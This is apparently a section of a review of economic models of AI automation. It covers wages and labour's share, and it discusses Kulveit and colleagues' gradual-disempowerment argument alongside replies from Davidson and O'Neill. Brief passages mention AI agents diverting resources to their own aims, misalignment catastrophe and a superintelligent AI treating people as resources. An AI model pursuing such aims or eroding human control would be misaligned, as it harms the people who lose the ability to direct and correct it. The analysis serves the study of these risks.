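Wages peak when machines can do about 70% of tasks. By 91% they have fallen back to their starting level, even if the other 9% of tasks still need a person. More machines would raise wages again. With 100 machines per worker, the wage at 90% automation would be about 30 instead of 1.2. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation, which tends to pull wages down, and investment, which pushes them up.

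In Korinek and Suh's main example, investment can make the stock of machines grow by up to 18% a year in the long run. That is very fast, and it depends on their assumption that a machine in a fully automated economy produces half its own cost every year. If some tasks always remain for people, their formulas give these results:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth | Labour's long-run share |
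|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year | 57% |
| 5% | 10% a year | 29% |
| 12% | 12% a year | 0% |
| 20% | none, after wages fall to what a machine earns | 0% |

In the third row, wages grow by 12% a year but output grows by 18%, so labour's share of output falls toward zero even as workers get richer. (Korinek and Suh's text gives the share as one in this case, but their equations imply zero.) Jones and Tonetti's historical rate of 1.7% a year is well within the range where wages rise.

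If machines eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much the household saves. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. In the slower case, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. In the faster case, they collapse after about three years. Their starting values imply that wages end up 64% lower than they began, while the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of human tasks, and wages start to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

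If 10% of income goes to minerals or land, their scarcity limits investment, and wages eventually fall to what machines earn, even when some tasks always need a person. A society could counteract this by reserving jobs such as priest or judge for people, or by slowing automation, but either would reduce output.

### What a worker is worth when AI can do the job

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Employers will then pay a worker no more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. If an hour of a translator's work takes $8 of computing, the translator can earn at most $8 an hour. Wages settle at or below this ceiling while output keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero and most income goes to the owners of computing power.

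Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how far away this is. If replacing a person takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, a low estimate for the human brain, then replacing 8 billion people would take 80,000 times the computing power that exists today. Trammell and Korinek report that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, total computing power would match that of all people in about 14 years, and labour could then receive at most half of all income. At the distant physical limit Restrepo cites, 10⁵⁴ operations a second, labour's share would be less than one part in 10²⁶.

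Restrepo also argues that AI can't reduce total wages. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so they must earn at least as much outside it. This offers limited reassurance because the economy in Restrepo's comparison starts with no computing power. Wages in Korinek and Suh's model also never fall below what people could earn without machines, but they do fall far below the level that machines had made possible. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and the rest of the economy could outbid it for them. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails in that case but expects AI to make such resources more plentiful.

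Trammell and Korinek's review reaches a similar conclusion about labour's share, which falls towards zero in almost every case where AI automates production. Wages are much harder to predict:

- If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for workers (σ between the two is above 1), wages rise rapidly, because abundant machines make the remaining differences valuable.
- If machines are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate unless technology also makes workers more productive.
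- If natural resources are scarce as well, wages fall towards zero with perfect substitutes and may go either way with imperfect ones. When resources receive 5% of income and technology improves only machines, wages rise as long as σ is below 20.

Better robots can also lower wages by drawing investment away from the tools people use. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, when equipment receives a third of income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as robots'.

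### Is labour's share already falling?

Employee pay and benefits make up about half of US gross domestic income. A fall in that share wouldn't by itself show that AI was the cause.

Labour's share falls whenever profits, rents or interest grow faster than pay, which can happen for many reasons. In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek judged that any increase in capital's share so far was modest and easy to attribute to forces other than AI. There would be better evidence of AI's effect if labour's share fell more in the industries that use AI most than in similar industries that use it little.

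The figure of about half also measures something narrower than the labour share in many growth models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts the American labour share at about 60% for over a century, but its source also counts an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. Comparing the two figures directly would exaggerate any fall in the labour share.

### How control could erode without a rebellion

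Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and without trying because companies need staff and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even dictatorships depend on some cooperation. States that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

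AI that could do all this work would remove the unintended influence and weaken the deliberate kind. A strike achieves little if AI can quickly replace the strikers. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies loses less by ignoring its citizens. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, unlike the problem in the previous section, where agents divert resources to their own aims.

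Competition drives companies to replace people, because a company that insists on human decisions loses business to faster rivals. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes replacing them more attractive. AI companies can also use their profits to lobby against taxes and rules that would protect people's incomes. People who lose economic power can therefore lose political power too, which makes the economic loss harder to reverse.

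Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, where people remain well off but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, where they struggle to get necessities. In an invented example, people's income grows by 2% a year for 20 years while the whole economy grows by 18% a year. People end up about 49% richer, but their share of the economy falls from 100% to about 5%. If the energy supply is fixed and divided in proportion to spending, they get only about a twentieth of the energy they used before. Relative disempowerment can therefore become absolute if both people and AI need something that is hard to produce more of.

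### What a growth model would have to change

This example is impossible in Korinek and Suh's model because the household owns everything the machines produce, so its income grows as fast as the economy. To represent Kulveit and colleagues' argument, a modeller would have to drop the assumption that property rights are secure. The share of output people keep would then depend partly on how much companies and the state still needed them. If fraud, weak courts and unfavourable laws took 3% of people's remaining ownership every year, people would have about 22% of their original ownership after 50 years. Pinter's model includes the share of income people can expect to keep, but that share depends on the damage AI agents do, not on politics.

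The models also assume that the purpose of production is people's consumption. In Korinek and Suh's model, the household builds machines only to consume more later, yet after full automation it invests 56% of output and consumes 44%. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP today. A large shift from consumption to data centres could be part of a prosperous future that people chose. It could also be the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which the economy builds ever more computing infrastructure for purposes that mean nothing to people. GDP could be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require a model with a variable for who decides what to build.

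The models also leave out government. Korinek and Suh's main model has none, and in many of the models of catastrophe, a planner who cares about everyone's well-being makes the decisions. A model of gradual disempowerment would need a government whose policies, including taxes and benefits, depend on how much power citizens have over it. If that power depended partly on people's income and work, a fall in wages could also reduce the benefits meant to make up for it.

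### Can ownership and votes replace work?

Davidson, who also built the Full Takeoff Model, replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people don't need wages to stay rich. If AI systems don't own property, all the income they produce goes to their owners. Owners could use AI to invest their money, so they wouldn't need to understand a fast-moving economy themselves. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them and give the money to people.

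The sums are manageable. If output grew by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's automated economy, it would be about five times as large after ten years. A 19% tax on that output could then pay every person as much as today's output per head.

Rich societies already support many people who don't work. Pensioners live on savings and benefits, and they keep their property and political influence because laws protect them and they vote. If ownership and votes are enough to protect pensioners, they might also be enough to protect everyone after full automation.

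But pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work. Workers fund many of their pensions, and those workers often expect a pension themselves and have parents who already receive one. Work is also a form of insurance, because someone who loses their savings today can usually get a job. After full automation, they would depend entirely on the state or on charity. The need for people's labour now helps laws and elections protect them, and no modern country has tested whether laws and elections can do so without it.

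Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI means losing control. People are often selfish or mistaken, and AI that truly served them might carry out their wishes better than they could themselves. This is a good reply if each person has an AI that represents their interests, but a weaker one if the AI systems in a ministry or company serve the institution, whose interests can diverge from those of its citizens or customers.

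Davidson also replies that a gradual process gives people time to see what is happening and respond, with AI's help, whereas a sudden takeover might not. This assumes that people would still have enough influence to respond once the problem was obvious. The feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe would reduce that influence along the way, so the best time to secure a claim on AI's income may be before wages fall.

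### Who are "people"?

Davidson disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about who would end up with power. Davidson doubts that the leaders of the main governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control if their AI told them the truth and served them. They would have strong reasons to coordinate to prevent it, and their small number should make that easier. On this view, falling wages would more likely leave a small number of owners, executives and officials with most of the power. Davidson guesses that all of humanity losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

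A model with one household can't show this concentration. Suppose 100 people earn the same wage, and ten of them also own all the machines. If labour receives 60% of income, the 90 people who own no machines receive 54%. If labour's share then falls to 5% while output rises tenfold, those 90 people receive 4.5% of income and are about 17% poorer than before. The ten owners are on average about 21 times richer. A one-household model of the same economy would show only that the household became ten times richer.

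Korinek and Suh's model has a similar problem. Its single firm stands for many competing businesses that take prices as given, so it can't overcharge for computing power, deny it to a rival or threaten to withhold it from a government. A few companies that owned most of the world's AI could do all three. States could also gain power if AI replaced the soldiers and officials who can now refuse orders. The race models in earlier sections include competing laboratories, but they are about how much risk the laboratories take, and they include no way for the public to influence the laboratories.

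Power can become concentrated without a coup. Davidson points out that owners could let competition continue while everyone else lost their bargaining power. Some people would still be able to direct, correct and stop AI, so this would count as success in a model that included only whether humans were in control. Most people would have no more say than if AI had taken over, though they might be treated very differently.

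### Is growth the wrong goal?

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) object to growth as a goal as well as to who benefits from it. They argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth is unlikely to serve human well-being or protect the environment, and that a superintelligent AI that learned to pursue growth might treat people as resources. They also point out that economic models of AI focus mainly on automating labour and leave out wider social and environmental effects.

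They would have societies aim for "enough" rather than maximum output, meeting everyone's needs while keeping resource use within the planet's limits. Their proposals include caps on energy and materials, a job guarantee, and treating AI as a publicly governed commons. They also want to change who owns computing power, for example by turning the leading laboratories into non-profits, nationalising AI development or creating an international institution to run it.

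Their objection applies more to governments that judge success by GDP than to most of the models in the earlier sections. The planner in Jones's models of extinction risk, for example, may turn down a great deal of growth to avoid a small risk. The claim that a growth-oriented economy would teach AI to pursue growth is speculative, since companies don't train their models to maximise GDP. They do train them to be useful and profitable, so the claim that competition for profit rewards speed over safety is better supported.

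Changing the goal also wouldn't remove every reason to race, since two governments that cared nothing for growth might still compete to build AI for military reasons. And public ownership doesn't by itself give the public control. A government that owned all the AI in its country would have the kind of income that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, which doesn't depend on its citizens' work. O'Neill and colleagues want citizens to have more direct power over such decisions, including through citizens' assemblies, but the assemblies would need a way to enforce their decisions when nobody could threaten to stop working.
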